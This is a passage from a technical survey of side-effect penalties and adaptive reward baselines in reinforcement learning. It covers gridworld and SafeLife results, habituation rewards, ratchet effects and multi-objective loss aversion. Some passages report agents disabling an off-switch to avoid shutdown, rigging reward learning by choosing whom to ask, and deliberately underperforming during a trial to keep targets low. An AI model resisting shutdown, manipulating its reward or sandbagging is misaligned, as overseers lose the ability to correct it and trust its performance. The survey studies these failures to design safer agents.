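| No rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

To pass the off-switch test, the agent had to let the designers shut it down. Without rollouts, it disabled the switch because it had two steps in which to do so. If it did nothing on the first step, it could still disable the switch on the second, so acting immediately seemed to change little. With an auxiliary reward of 1 for each step the agent stayed on, the difference between acting immediately and waiting was only 1. Comparing with actual shutdown would have given a difference of 250 at the discount factor of 0.996.

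Krakovna and colleagues found the same split between losses and absolute differences in an off-switch world where the baseline was inaction since the start. But their agents with a starting-state baseline left the switch alone, while the agent in the table disabled it, so the result for that baseline evidently depends on details of the set-up.

The future-tasks experiments added a harder puzzle, in which agents collected coins and could push boxes into places they could not retrieve them from. With two coins and two boxes, an agent without a penalty caused two side effects per episode. An agent rewarded for being able to return to the starting state also caused two, because collecting a coin already made returning impossible. The future-tasks agent caused none. With three coins and three boxes, exact calculation ran out of memory, and a neural-network version caused 1.04 side effects per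 episode instead of 3. In the sushi world, the network version interfered in 64 percent of episodes without a baseline and in 5 percent with one.

Each gridworld isolates a single incentive, so these results confirm the reasoning about the baselines but provide little evidence about incentives that nobody thought to test. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues also tuned μ separately for each penalty and world, using a hidden score for the behaviour they wanted, but a designer who had that score could use it as the reward.

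### SafeLife

Relative reachability needs the distance between every pair of states, which is impractical in a large world. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a test with billions of states. Its levels follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns, and can easily destroy fragile green patterns that are not part of its reward. The paper concluded that both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed further research before they could handle large, changing worlds.

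Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied attainable utility preservation to four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary reward. To obtain it, they trained a network to compress each view of the grid into one number, and used that number as the reward. They measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with those that would have been there without the agent. The table compares the results with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, trained without a penalty:

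| Task | Points | Side effects relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | more than PPO | 28% |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |
| Build patterns, many green cells | fewer than PPO | 63% |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% |

An agent with a simpler penalty, which counted the cells that differed from the starting state, often caused fewer side effects in the first three tasks but earned fewer points. Little changed in those tasks unless the agent changed it, so the starting state was a reasonable guide to what would have happened without the agent. In the last task, where yellow cells kept appearing, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned nothing.

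These results show that the method can work outside tiny worlds, but it is not clear why. In the gridworld with the crate, about five random auxiliary rewards were enough, and adding more reduced side effects. In SafeLife, one auxiliary reward worked well, and four or eight worked worse. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern makes many goals harder at once, so even one arbitrary goal is enough to detect the damage. They tested the agents in the levels used for training, except in a follow-up experiment that used a new level for every episode. Side effects increased there but stayed below PPO's.

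The agent's behavior depended heavily on the penalty weight, μ. At five times the default μ the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. A large μ also prevented the agent from completing the gridworlds. Finishing the episode there reduced every auxiliary return to zero, so the penalty for reaching the goal was exactly μ and the net reward was 1 − μ. With μ above 1, the agent never finished. Designers can start with a large weight and lower it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction may take the agent directly from doing nothing to causing harm.

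Work from 2025 and 2026 has adapted these designs but has not settled which baseline to use. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) apply the penalty to language-model agents. They replace auxiliary returns with scores from several overseers, and they use a weight that rises after failures and falls after safe actions. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only changes for the worse, judged by the values the agent imagines for the results of its actions. This leaves the agent free to make improvements, but it removes the protection against the agent avoiding shutdown that Turner and colleagues wanted from the absolute difference.

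### What counts as doing nothing

Lindner and colleagues argue that inaction is a poor baseline for any task that needs continuous control. An agent driving on a motorway, unlike a cleaning robot, cannot safely stand still. A baseline of inaction since the start has the same problem if the agent takes over a moving car.

Krakovna and colleagues had instead argued in their 2020 paper that the baseline only has to represent what happens by default, even if that is unsafe, so that the agent is not held responsible for harm it didn't cause. This works well for the sushi, but not for the coffee in the car, where the default is so bad that it hides harm the agent does cause.

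The baseline could instead be to keep following the road, or to follow a policy that experts know to be safe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal by Kosoy, in which the reference value is the expected performance of an agent that always hands control to a human. All of these require someone to specify sensible behaviour for the task, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Inaction baselines also raise problems in decision theory, since an agent can sometimes lower its penalty by restricting its own future actions.

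Chaos creates another difficulty. If small movements eventually change the weather, the world after any action differs greatly from the world after inaction. A large μ then stops the agent from acting at all, and a small one fails to prevent real harm. Lindner and colleagues favour Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities instead of single histories. Raising an arm changes which storms occur but hardly changes the probability of a hurricane, so the penalty would be small. As far as Lindner and colleagues knew in 2021, nobody had yet turned this idea into a working method.

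### Who chooses what to measure

Choosing a measure of difference involves judging which differences matter. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested tracking billions of features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. But a list of physical quantities can give absurd results. Naiff and Goel retell Armstrong's argument about an agent whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing everyone on Earth is trivial compared with that shift.

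Attainable utility preservation partly avoids the problem, since random goals were enough to protect crates and green cells. But random goals don't reflect which changes people would mind. In another version of the chemical plant, the penalty depends on the mass of waste, so the agent picks a process that releases a little poison over one that releases more oxygen, and no value of μ corrects this. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by importance and learning the weights from human feedback, which would make the penalty depend on human judgement again.

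Naiff and Goel think a judgement about whether an action is high-impact may be easier to obtain than a full account of human values. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good can still agree that it is a large change. Designers could also be cautious and treat an action as high-impact if anyone considers it so.

Another objection is that these measures protect only the agent's own abilities. A robot that locks a tool cupboard and keeps the key loses nothing, but its colleagues do. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead use the returns that others can expect. When the agent finishes, it gets an extra reward based on

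Σ P(V) min(V(s), V(s₀)),

where s₀ is the starting state and each V is a possible value function for the others, with probability P(V). If a colleague's expected return was 8 at the start, reducing it to 2 costs the agent 6 points, before weighting, and raising it to 9 earns nothing. This is again a penalty on losses alone, measured from the starting state. Interference is less of a danger in this set-up because the others act only after the agent has finished.

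### When undoing is right

The stepwise baseline removes every incentive to undo an action, while a baseline of inaction since the start encourages the agent to undo almost everything. Neither is right in general, because an agent should close the door it opened on its way to the shop but should not put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish these cases by whether the effect is part of the task. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop, whereas keeping the vase whole is the purpose of the rescue.

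One proposal is to use inaction since the start as the baseline and rely on the task reward to stop the agent from undoing what the task was meant to achieve. In the belt example, the designer could give the robot a reward of 1 for every step on which the vase is whole, instead of a single reward for the rescue. Leaving the vase on the shelf is then better than breaking it as long as μ is below about 16, since the penalty is 0.06μ per step.

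Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also be large enough to make it ignore other harm in the rewarded states. Some tasks have no finished state to reward. An agent that is rewarded for as long as the task stays done also has a reason to resist being switched off.

A designer could instead restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. After the rescue, the baseline would start with the vase on the shelf, so the robot would have no reason to undo the rescue. This suits tasks with occasional rewards. Naiff and Goel consider having the agent plan several steps ahead and compare the result with inaction over the same short period. The agent would close the door behind itself but leave old changes alone, which matters because people may have come to rely on them.

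Naiff and Goel also describe a penalty by Griffin and colleagues that applies only to lasting effects. The penalty at each step is γd(s′, b′) − d(s, b), where s′ and b′ are the agent's state and the comparison state at the next step. As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the discounted difference at the end of the episode. The agent can therefore leave a door open for a while with no net penalty, provided it closes the door before the episode ends. But if the baseline is inaction since the start, the agent still has a reason to put the vase back.

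Lindner and colleagues propose making the distinction with a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which. The agent could undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. This would keep the vase on the shelf and still let the agent close the door, but it requires a causal model of the world and a task with a definite goal.

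## Baselines that follow the agent's own experience

The baselines in the previous section describe the world without the agent's latest actions, or before it acted at all. A designer can instead compare each reward with the agent's own history, such as its recent average reward or the reward it had learned to expect, or with a better reward it has not yet reached. People also soon get used to improvements in their lives, which psychologists call habituation, and compare what they have with what they want.

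### Habituation and comparison as rewards

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether these human habits might help an agent learn. They gave Q-learning agents the reward

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q(s, a)) + w₃(r − ρ),

where r is the original reward and Q(s, a) is the agent's current estimate of its return from action a in state s. The second term makes a reward less valuable once the agent expects it. The third compares the reward with an aspiration level, ρ, that the designer chooses. The designer judges the agent only by how much of the original reward it collects, so f is just a training tool.

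The agents lived in a grid of 7 × 7 squares with walls. Food gave a reward of 1, poison −1 and other squares nothing. In the first version, an agent could stay at the food once it found it. In the second, each visit to the food sent it to a random square. In the third, it could stay, but the food moved every 1,250 steps. The fourth was like the second on a 13 × 13 grid, where rewards were rarer. For each kind of reward, Dubey and colleagues searched for the best weights, aspiration level, learning rate and amount of random exploration. The table gives the average total of the original reward over 100 grids:

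| Grid | Original reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent restarts after each visit | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Large grid with restarts | very low | very low | 103 | 130 |

Comparison helped mainly by making the agents explore, just as subtracting 10 from every return led the parcel robot to try the lift. With ρ = 0.9, an empty square gives a negative reward, so the agent moves on to squares whose estimates are still zero.

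By Wiewiora's result, a fixed ρ in an endless task affects learning in the same way as raising an ordinary agent's initial estimates, here to 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90. Dubey and colleagues report that high initial estimates could not explain the benefit of comparison, but they may not have tested values this high.

The expectation term also has a simpler equivalent. With w₁ = w₂ = 1 and no comparison, the error that drives learning is

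2r − Q + γ max Q′ − Q = 2(r + (γ/2) max Q′ − Q),

where max Q′ is the best estimate in the next state. This is ordinary Q-learning with twice the learning rate and half the discount factor. More generally, the term divides γ by 1 + w₂, which makes the agent short-sighted and can change its best policy. A reward of 3 that is three steps away is worth 2.91 at γ = 0.99 but only 0.36 at γ = 0.495, so the agent would rather have a reward of 1 now.

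Short-sightedness helped when the food moved. In a four-square demonstration, an agent with only the original reward learned to value the food square at up to 100 and stayed there long after the food had gone. Adding the comparison term brought the value close to 5, and adding both the comparison and expectation terms brought it to about 1.04, so these agents left much sooner. But every agent had γ = 0.99, so the experiments don't show that the expectation term works better than lowering γ. Dubey and colleagues also chose the best settings on the same 100 grids they used for the scores. This favours rewards with more settings to adjust, although it probably doesn't explain a doubling of the score.

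### Lasting dissatisfaction

Too much comparison made some agents avoid the food. To find out why comparison alone did worse on the large grid, Dubey and colleagues built a simpler version in which reaching the food always sent the agent back to its starting area. The agent received a small negative reward on every visit to that area, so its estimates there kept falling and it began to avoid the food to avoid the restart. In one run, an agent standing next to the food learned to reach it in three steps instead of one. Adding the expectation term prevented this. With γ = 0.99, comparison alone can push the estimate for an empty square down to −100w₃ρ, while adding the expectation term with w₂ = 0.6 limits the fall to about −1.6w₃ρ. Lowering ρ by 10 percent halfway through the agent's life worked about as well as adding the expectation term.

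Dubey and colleagues used f as a rough measure of an agent's happiness. On the grids, the agents that collected the most food were usually somewhat unhappy. Agents with very low aspirations were happy and did badly, because even an empty square gave them a positive reward.

They then tested aspiration levels on a simpler problem, in which an agent chose 5,000 times among ten options with random payoffs. The table shows the average total payoff without an aspiration level, with a fixed one and with one that changed on a schedule:

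| Payoffs | No aspiration | Fixed | Changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options differ widely | 4,384 | 4,649 | 4,796 |
| Options are nearly equal | 4,792 | 4,786 | 4,791 |
| Payoffs shuffled once | 4,191 | 4,561 | 4,559 |
| Payoffs drift constantly | 32,220 | 30,880 | 34,609 |

When the options were nearly equal, comparison brought no benefit but still made the agent's average reward negative. The best option had an average payoff of 1 and the fixed aspiration level was 3.5, so even choosing that option every time gave an average reward of −2.5. When payoffs drifted, the best schedule raised the aspiration level at every step, from 1.5 to 26.5. The agent compared recent payoffs with a higher aspiration level than older ones, which made neglected options look better and led it to try them again. Its average payoff, about 6.9 per step, was higher than the other agents', while its reward f kept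 falling.

A standard exploration method, which gives a bonus to options the agent has rarely tried, scored 4,876 when the options differed widely, better than any of the aspiration levels. Comparing rewards with an aspiration level is therefore a workable way to encourage exploration, but not clearly the best one.

### Happiness as a prediction error

The expectation term used by Dubey and colleagues compares an immediate reward with an estimate of the whole future return, so it is often negative even when nothing has gone wrong. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, include the future on both sides. They define happiness as the prediction error,

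r + γV(s′) − V(s).

The parcel robot whose lift stopped at every floor had an error of −2.7, so it was unhappy by this definition. Daswani and Leike give the example of an airline passenger who gets a free drink and then hears that the engines have failed. The drink is better than she expected, but the news about her future is much worse, so she is unhappy overall.

An agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, however large its rewards are, because good and bad luck cancel out. Similarly, people tend to return to their usual level of happiness after a major event. However, the definition did not clearly beat a simpler one on human data. Daswani and Leike applied it to a smartphone game in which thousands of people chose between sure rewards and gambles and rated their happiness. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, compared with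 0.59 for a model based on rewards alone. Adding loss aversion with λ = 1.7 raised the figure to 0.60. The expected reward in the game was close to zero, so the two definitions made similar predictions.

An agent could also make itself happy by keeping its expectations low. Suppose rewards are never negative, γ is 0.9 and the agent fixes every estimate at −10. Its prediction error is then r − 9 + 10 = r + 1, which is always positive. But the agent can no longer tell good actions from bad ones. Daswani and Leike point out that an agent that maximises its own happiness is no longer a reinforcement learner.

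The economist Alan Beggs developed a model in which reference points adapt without this problem. In Beggs (2021), *Reference Points and Learning*, the agent has a separate expectation for each state and corrects it with a gain-loss function, which can weight losses more heavily, much as in the method of Shen and colleagues. Once learning settles, each state has the value

V(s) = R + GC(γV(s′)),

where R is the immediate reward and GC is the sure amount that the agent treats as equivalent to its uncertain future. With a kinked gain-loss function, GC is an expectile.

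The agent in this model chooses the action with the largest expected gain over its reference point, but doesn't try to lower that point. The reference point is the value of its current state, which includes future gains and losses. An earlier version, Beggs (2015), considers an agent that doesn't adjust its reference point to the state. Such an agent might work less when conditions are good, like a taxi driver who goes home after earning a target amount.

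### What a moving average does to the return

A designer might instead put the adaptive baseline into the reward itself. The simplest version is a running average, b, that moves by a fraction α of the gap at each step:

b_{t+1} = b_t + α(r_t − b_t).

The agent's new reward is r_t − b_t, which equals (b_{t+1} − b_t)/α. Without discounting, the sum over T steps is therefore

(b_T − b_0)/α.

Only the final baseline matters when comparing policies, because the starting value is the same for all of them. Since b keeps a fraction 1 − α of its old value at each step, a reward received k steps before the last one has weight (1 − α)^k. With α = 0.1, a reward 20 steps before the end has weight 0.12, and one 50 steps before the end has weight 0.005.

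This makes it best to save effort for late in the episode. Suppose the parcel robot works for 20 hours and has one spare battery, which allows ten extra deliveries in the first hour or eight in the last, when fewer parcels are waiting. An ordinary agent would use it in the first hour. With the moving baseline, the ten early deliveries are worth only 1.35 and the eight late ones are worth 8, so the robot saves the battery for the last hour.

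Discounting over an endless task removes this distortion. Let R be the discounted sum of the rewards and B the discounted sum of the baselines. The update rule gives

B = b₀ + γ[(1 − α)B + αR],

and solving for B gives

R − B = [(1 − γ)R − b₀] / [1 − γ(1 − α)].

The new return is the ordinary return multiplied by (1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 − α)), minus a constant, so the best policy is the same. As with potential-based shaping, the intermediate changes cancel, but when an episode ends, the baseline's last value stays in the return and causes problems.

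The signal is weaker, however. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the multiplier is about 0.09, because a reward of 1 gives the agent 1 immediately but raises later baselines by a discounted total of about 0.91. With a slower baseline (α = 0.01), the multiplier is 0.50. The agent also needs to know b to predict its future rewards, because the same state gives a different reward when b is different.

### Refusing a free reward

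Loss aversion breaks this equivalence, even in an endless task. Suppose α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and the baseline starts at zero. The agent can accept a single bonus of 10, after which it gets nothing, or refuse and get nothing throughout. If it accepts, the first four steps are:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Difference | 10 | −5 | −2.5 | −1.25 |
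| Difference with λ = 2 | 10 | −10 | −5 | −2.5 |

With λ = 1, the bonus has a discounted value of 1.82 over the endless task, so the agent accepts it. With λ = 2, the value is −6.36, and the agent refuses free reward because later rewards would count as losses against the raised baseline. This is another round trip that lowers a loss-averse agent's total value, since the baseline rises and then falls back.

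Even slight loss aversion can have this effect. The agent refuses the bonus whenever

λ > 1 + (1 − γ)/(γα),

which is 1.22 in the example and only 1.10 at γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1. A permanent improvement doesn't cause the same problem, because the baseline rises to meet the new level and never has to fall. The agent therefore favours steady or rising rewards over temporary gains, even when the temporary gains would add more in total.

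### The ratchet effect

Economists study a similar problem in workplaces, called the ratchet effect, in which people work less hard because good results lead to higher targets. Bhaskar (2014) describes how a Soviet factory that met its target got a higher one in later years, which gave its manager less reason to work hard. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled this as a choice over many periods, in which a firm weighs a larger reward now against more ambitious targets later.

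The moving average has the same effect when it tracks the agent's output but not its effort. Suppose each extra parcel earns the robot 1 but uses battery power worth 0.2. With an ordinary reward, the robot gains 0.8 and makes the delivery. If b follows only the parcels, at γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the delivery is worth 0.09 − 0.2 = −0.11, and the robot leaves the parcel behind. If the designer subtracts the battery use before calculating b, the parcel's reward and the battery penalty shrink by the same factor, and the robot delivers the parcel. A factory manager's target works like the baseline that follows only parcels, because it follows output and ignores the manager's effort.

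A trial period makes the incentive much stronger. If the designers set b to the robot's deliveries in a one-week trial and keep it there for the next nine weeks, each extra parcel delivered during the trial raises the robot's reward by 1 that week and lowers it by 9 in total over the following weeks. The robot then does best by delivering as little as possible until the trial ends.

*The Ratchet Effect*, which uses nine annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019, found strong evidence that employers raise targets after good performance. It also shows that tests in earlier research could detect a ratchet effect where none existed, so higher targets alone do not prove that managers held back. A reinforcement learning agent may be more likely to hold back than a manager, since training can find this strategy by trial and error and the agent has no career or reputation to protect.

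### Keeping the baseline out of the agent's control

One remedy is to calculate b from something the agent cannot influence. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied a more general version of the problem, in which an agent learns its reward function while trying to maximise it. They call the learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the expected result, and uninfluenceable if the result depends only on facts about the environment that the agent discovers but does not create. A baseline that follows the agent's own rewards does not meet the second condition, because the agent's actions help to determine it.

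In one example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker, for a reward of 10, or a doctor, for a reward of 1. The agent moved through a small grid, where it could ask either parent which reward function counted and then collect money or a stethoscope. Each move cost 0.1. When the agent knew that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", it walked to the mother and back before collecting the money, for a total of 9.5. Going straight to the money would have been better under either reward function, but the agent needed the mother's answer to make the easier one, banker, count.

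When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided asking. It remained officially undecided and took the money, which it valued at 4.9, although the reward under the correct function was −0.1. An agent with a moving baseline can similarly avoid good results that would raise its baseline.

Armstrong and colleagues also show that an agent can still manipulate its reward when it can't change the expected result. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent can arrange beforehand to be rewarded when the other side wins. Each side still has an even chance of being the one whose victory counts, but the agent now only has to lose, which is much easier.

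Their solution is to base the reward on what would have happened if the agent had followed some default policy. They compare three instructions about a reward written in an envelope. If someone wrote it an hour ago, the agent cannot affect it. If someone will write it in an hour, the agent can write the reward itself. If the instruction refers to what someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, interfering with the envelope no longer helps. In the grid, the default was to ask the mother. The agent that used this default went straight to the money in the first case, for a reward of 9.9, and straight to the stethoscope in the second, for 0.9.

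For the parcel robot, b could be the number of parcels an older robot would have delivered that day if the new one had stayed in its dock. If b were instead the number the older robot actually delivers, the new robot could lower it by blocking the lift. The counterfactual version removes this incentive, but it requires a reliable model of the building, as an inaction baseline does. Armstrong and colleagues add that designers must define such a process carefully in advance, because one that people can modify while the agent runs is almost certainly riggable.

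Designers can also set the baseline in advance, which makes it less adaptable. In experiments by Dubey and colleagues where payoffs drifted, agents with a fixed aspiration level did worse than agents with none. Agents whose aspiration level rose on a set schedule did best, and they couldn't influence that level. But the researchers found the schedule by testing many options on the same kind of problem, which a designer can do only if the changes are predictable.

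A second remedy keeps the moving average but gives the agent no credit for changing it. The algorithm evaluates every action against the same sequence of baselines, whichever action the agent takes. In the bonus example, accepting is then worth 10 more than refusing for any λ, because the two choices differ only in the first step. Reward centering comes close to this because its average moves slowly and is not an input to the value estimates. A policy-gradient method that sums r − b over a whole episode still gives the agent credit for changing the average, because the sum includes each action's effect on later baselines.

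The same idea works for an expectation that changes as the agent learns. If the agent's reward is its prediction error, the agent gets extra reward whenever its estimate for a state drops after it arrives there and before it leaves. The designer can prevent this by subtracting the estimate used on arrival, as in potential-based shaping with changing potentials.

Under both versions of this second remedy, the baseline still adapts to harm, as it does with weighted prediction errors. If the parcel robot regularly breaks three vases an hour, at −1 each, b approaches −3 and the breakages stop counting as losses. Breaking none would then count as a gain of 3, without the extra weight given to losses.

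## Loss aversion across several goals

If the parcel robot earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 5 for a broken vase, each delivery makes up for two broken vases, however many the robot has already broken. A designer can avoid this by keeping a separate score for each goal, passing each score through a concave function (one that gets less steep as the score rises) and adding the results. An extra point then raises the total more when it is added to a low score than to a high one, so the agent works first on the goal that is furthest behind.

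### SFELLA and the alternatives

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, proposed a function called SFELLA, short for split-function exp-log loss aversion:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) when x > 0, and f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) when x ≤ 0.

A gain of 1 is worth 0.69 and a loss of 1 is worth −1.72, so the loss counts about 2.5 times as much. A loss of 3 counts about 14 times as much as a gain of 3. The slope of the curve is 20 at −3 and 0.25 at +3, so a small improvement to a goal at −3 is worth 80 times as much as the same improvement to a goal at +3.

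For small amounts, the asymmetry almost disappears. A loss of 0.1 counts only 1.1 times as much as a gain of 0.1, because the two halves of the curve have the same slope where they meet. SFELLA therefore has no single loss-aversion coefficient and doesn't make an agent cautious about very small bets.

Smith and colleagues chose the function to meet several design principles. It should protect the goal that is doing worst while still considering the others, unlike the maximin rule, which judges each option only by its lowest score. It should keep the goals in balance, since nobody knows the correct exchange rate between two moral values or two people's interests. It should also have a consistent zero point, with f(0) = 0, gains staying positive and losses staying negative, so that the agent can compare an action with doing nothing, which has a value of zero. In later work, they added that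 the agent should still respond to large gains, cope with many goals, and give priority to any goal that becomes strongly negative, even if the designer didn't name that goal in advance.

An earlier function by Rolf, called MORE, is −e^(−x) for both gains and losses. Adding 1 gives it the required zero point without changing any choices. It then gives losses the same values as SFELLA, but no gain is worth more than 1. So with two goals, no gain on one can make up for a loss of more than 0.69 on the other. Under SFELLA, a gain of 4.6 makes up for a loss of 1, but making up for a loss of 2 takes a gain of 594.

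Vamplew and colleagues had used a thresholded ordering instead. It compares options on the safety goal first, treating all scores above a set threshold as equal, and considers the main goal only if the options tie. The table applies each rule to four options:

| Main goal, safety goal | Plain sum | SFELLA | MORE plus 1 | Rank with a safety threshold of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3rd |
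| 1, 1 | 2 | 1.39 | 1.26 | 2nd |
| 10, −1 | 9 | 0.68 | −0.72 | 1st |
| 10, −2 | 8 | −3.99 | −5.39 | 4th |

SFELLA and MORE both rank the balanced second option first, but only one of them ranks the third above doing nothing. The thresholded ordering puts the third option first because its safety score just meets the threshold. With a safety score of −1.01, it would rank below doing nothing.

In their main experiment, Smith and colleagues applied these functions at the moment of choice. The agent learned an ordinary value for each goal and action, then took the action whose transformed values had the highest sum. A designer usually can't get the same behaviour from a single reward. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate found that most tasks with several goals can't be expressed as one number per step that depends only on the current situation.

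### Bottles, boxes and doors

Smith and colleagues tested the functions in four gridworlds. In Breakable Bottles, the agent has to deliver two bottles along a short corridor. If it carries both at once, it has a 10 percent chance of dropping one on each square, and a dropped bottle breaks. In Unbreakable Bottles, the agent can pick a dropped bottle up again. In Sokoban, as in the earlier box world, the agent can choose a quick push that traps the box in a corner or a slower one that doesn't. In Doors, the agent can take six moves to go through the doors and leave them open, eight to go through and close them, or ten to walk around them.

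Each agent had one reward for finishing quickly and another for avoiding side effects. A hidden score combined speed with larger penalties for lasting damage, such as 50 points for each broken bottle. The table shows the average hidden score over 5,000 training episodes and 100 runs:

| World | SFELLA | Thresholded ordering | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 |
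| Unbreakable Bottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 |

By the end of training, SFELLA and the thresholded ordering did equally well in every environment except Sokoban. In the other environments, the SFELLA agent made fewer mistakes while learning, which matters if an agent has to learn in the real world.

The threshold slowed learning in Breakable Bottles because an agent holding two bottles stopped trying to finish. Every move risked a drop that would take the safety score below the threshold, and no gain in speed could make up for that. In some runs, the agent's progress stalled around episode 2,000, and it caught up only around episode 4,000. By then it explored less and no longer got into that position.

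If smoothness helps SFELLA, rounding its inputs should lower its scores. Smith and colleagues rounded the side-effect value to the nearest hundredth, whole number or hundred, and SFELLA scored 6.61, 4.08 and 1.39 respectively in Breakable Bottles. The decline supports this explanation, although rounding to the nearest hundred also removes almost all information about side effects. In Doors, rounding to whole numbers slightly improved the score.

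#### Sensitivity to scale

Smith and colleagues repeated the tests with each reward multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 and 100. In Breakable Bottles, rescaling the main reward hardly affected SFELLA, whose scores stayed between 5.51 and 6.54. Rescaling the reward for side effects changed its scores much more, and multiplying that reward by 100 lowered the score to −3.49.

The poor result in Sokoban also depended on the scale of the rewards. SFELLA's score rose from −10.29 to 10.92 when the reward for side effects was ten times larger, and to 10.86 when the main reward was a hundred times smaller. The plain sum reached 10.82 with the smaller main reward, so the weight on side effects mattered more here than the shape of the function. The thresholded ordering scored about 10.8 at every scale of the main reward, because it uses that reward only to rank options.

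SFELLA depends on scale because its exponential half grows so fast. A loss of 0.1 metres counts 1.1 times as much as an equal gain, but the same loss written as 10 centimetres counts over 9,000 times as much. Smith and colleagues designed the function for scores that mostly lie between −3 and 3. They suggest rescaling each goal so that its average distance from zero is 1, but they did not test this.

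The choice of baseline also affects each goal's weight. Under MORE, raising one goal's baseline by 1 multiplies its weight by about 2.7, because −e^(−(x − 1)) = −e × e^(−x). An inaction baseline would give zero the same meaning for every goal, but it would not determine the units.

With many goals, almost every action worsens the outcome for at least one of them, so a concave sum may favour doing nothing. Smith and colleagues propose that the agent ask a human for help when the concave sum rules out the action a plain sum would choose and leaves no other usable plan.

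### Food, drink and gold

In later experiments, the same researchers compared SFELLA with MORE in a world where the agent must maintain supplies of food and drink, and collecting one uses up the other. With a plain sum, the agent settled on one resource to avoid the penalty for moving between them, but with either concave function it collected both. Like agents with a loss weight on the whole return, these agents needed running totals, one for each goal, in which older amounts gradually faded.

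The researchers then added gold, which never ran down, but the agent had to give up food and drink to collect it. They raised its value in stages from 0.1 to 1.6 per visit. At the highest value, the SFELLA agent spent more than 250 of its last 5,000 steps on the gold, giving up only a little food and drink, while the MORE agent spent 40 steps on it. The MORE agent visited the gold most when it was worth between 0.2 and 0.4, and less often as its value rose further.

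This happened because MORE puts a ceiling on gains. Suppose, ignoring the fading, that the agent has already visited the gold ten times. At 0.1 per visit, its total is 1, and the next visit is worth e^(−1) − e^(−1.1) = 0.035 under MORE. At 1.6 per visit, its total is 16, and the next visit is worth less than a millionth. Under SFELLA, those visits are worth 0.049 and 0.090. As the gold becomes more valuable, the worth of the eleventh visit under SFELLA levels off at about 0.095 instead of falling toward zero as it does under MORE.

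Whether the ceiling is a fault depends on the goal. An agent that raises money for a hospital should not put less effort into fundraising when donors become more generous. But a ceiling suits needs that the agent can fully meet, or motives that should have lower priority than those needs. *Getting Priorities Right* (Al-Husaini and Rolf, 2022) used a framework called C-MORE to balance an agent's curiosity against more urgent needs.

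### Levels and changes

Smith and colleagues also tested a function called SEBA, for squared error based alignment. It leaves the main goal unchanged and replaces the safety score x with −x², assuming x is never positive. If x is minus the number of bottles on the floor, the penalty is 1 for one bottle, 4 for two and 9 for three. The third bottle therefore adds 5 to the penalty, five times as much as the first.

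SEBA did no better than the plain sum in these worlds, scoring 1.43 in Breakable Bottles and −14.98 in Sokoban. The researchers later found that this was because the function needed the current level of violation, but the gridworlds supplied the change in that level at each step. Each dropped bottle was therefore a change of −1, which squares to a penalty of 1, so the third drop was penalised no more than the first. Picking up a bottle was a change of +1, which also squares to 1, so the formula penalised it as much as dropping one.

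A function that puts extra weight on large shortfalls only works as intended if its input is the size of the shortfall. A designer can subtract the function's output from the reward at every step, so that a bottle that lies on the floor for 20 steps is penalized 20 times as much as one dropped on the last step. The designer can instead reward decreases in the output and penalize increases. If the function squares the number of bottles on the floor, going from three bottles to two earns 9 − 4 = 5, and without discounting, dropping a bottle and picking it up again has a total reward of zero.

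Applying the function to the changes themselves penalizes an agent for making a change and then undoing it, as loss weights on a single reward do. Under SFELLA, the −1 for opening a door becomes −1.72, while the +1 for closing it becomes only +0.69. When Smith and colleagues applied SFELLA to the rewards instead of the learned values in one experiment, it lost its advantage in Breakable Bottles and did much worse than the thresholded ordering in Doors. The small reward for closing a door may have contributed, although the researchers suspected that transformed rewards kept the agent from exploring.

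### Setpoints and homeostatic rewards

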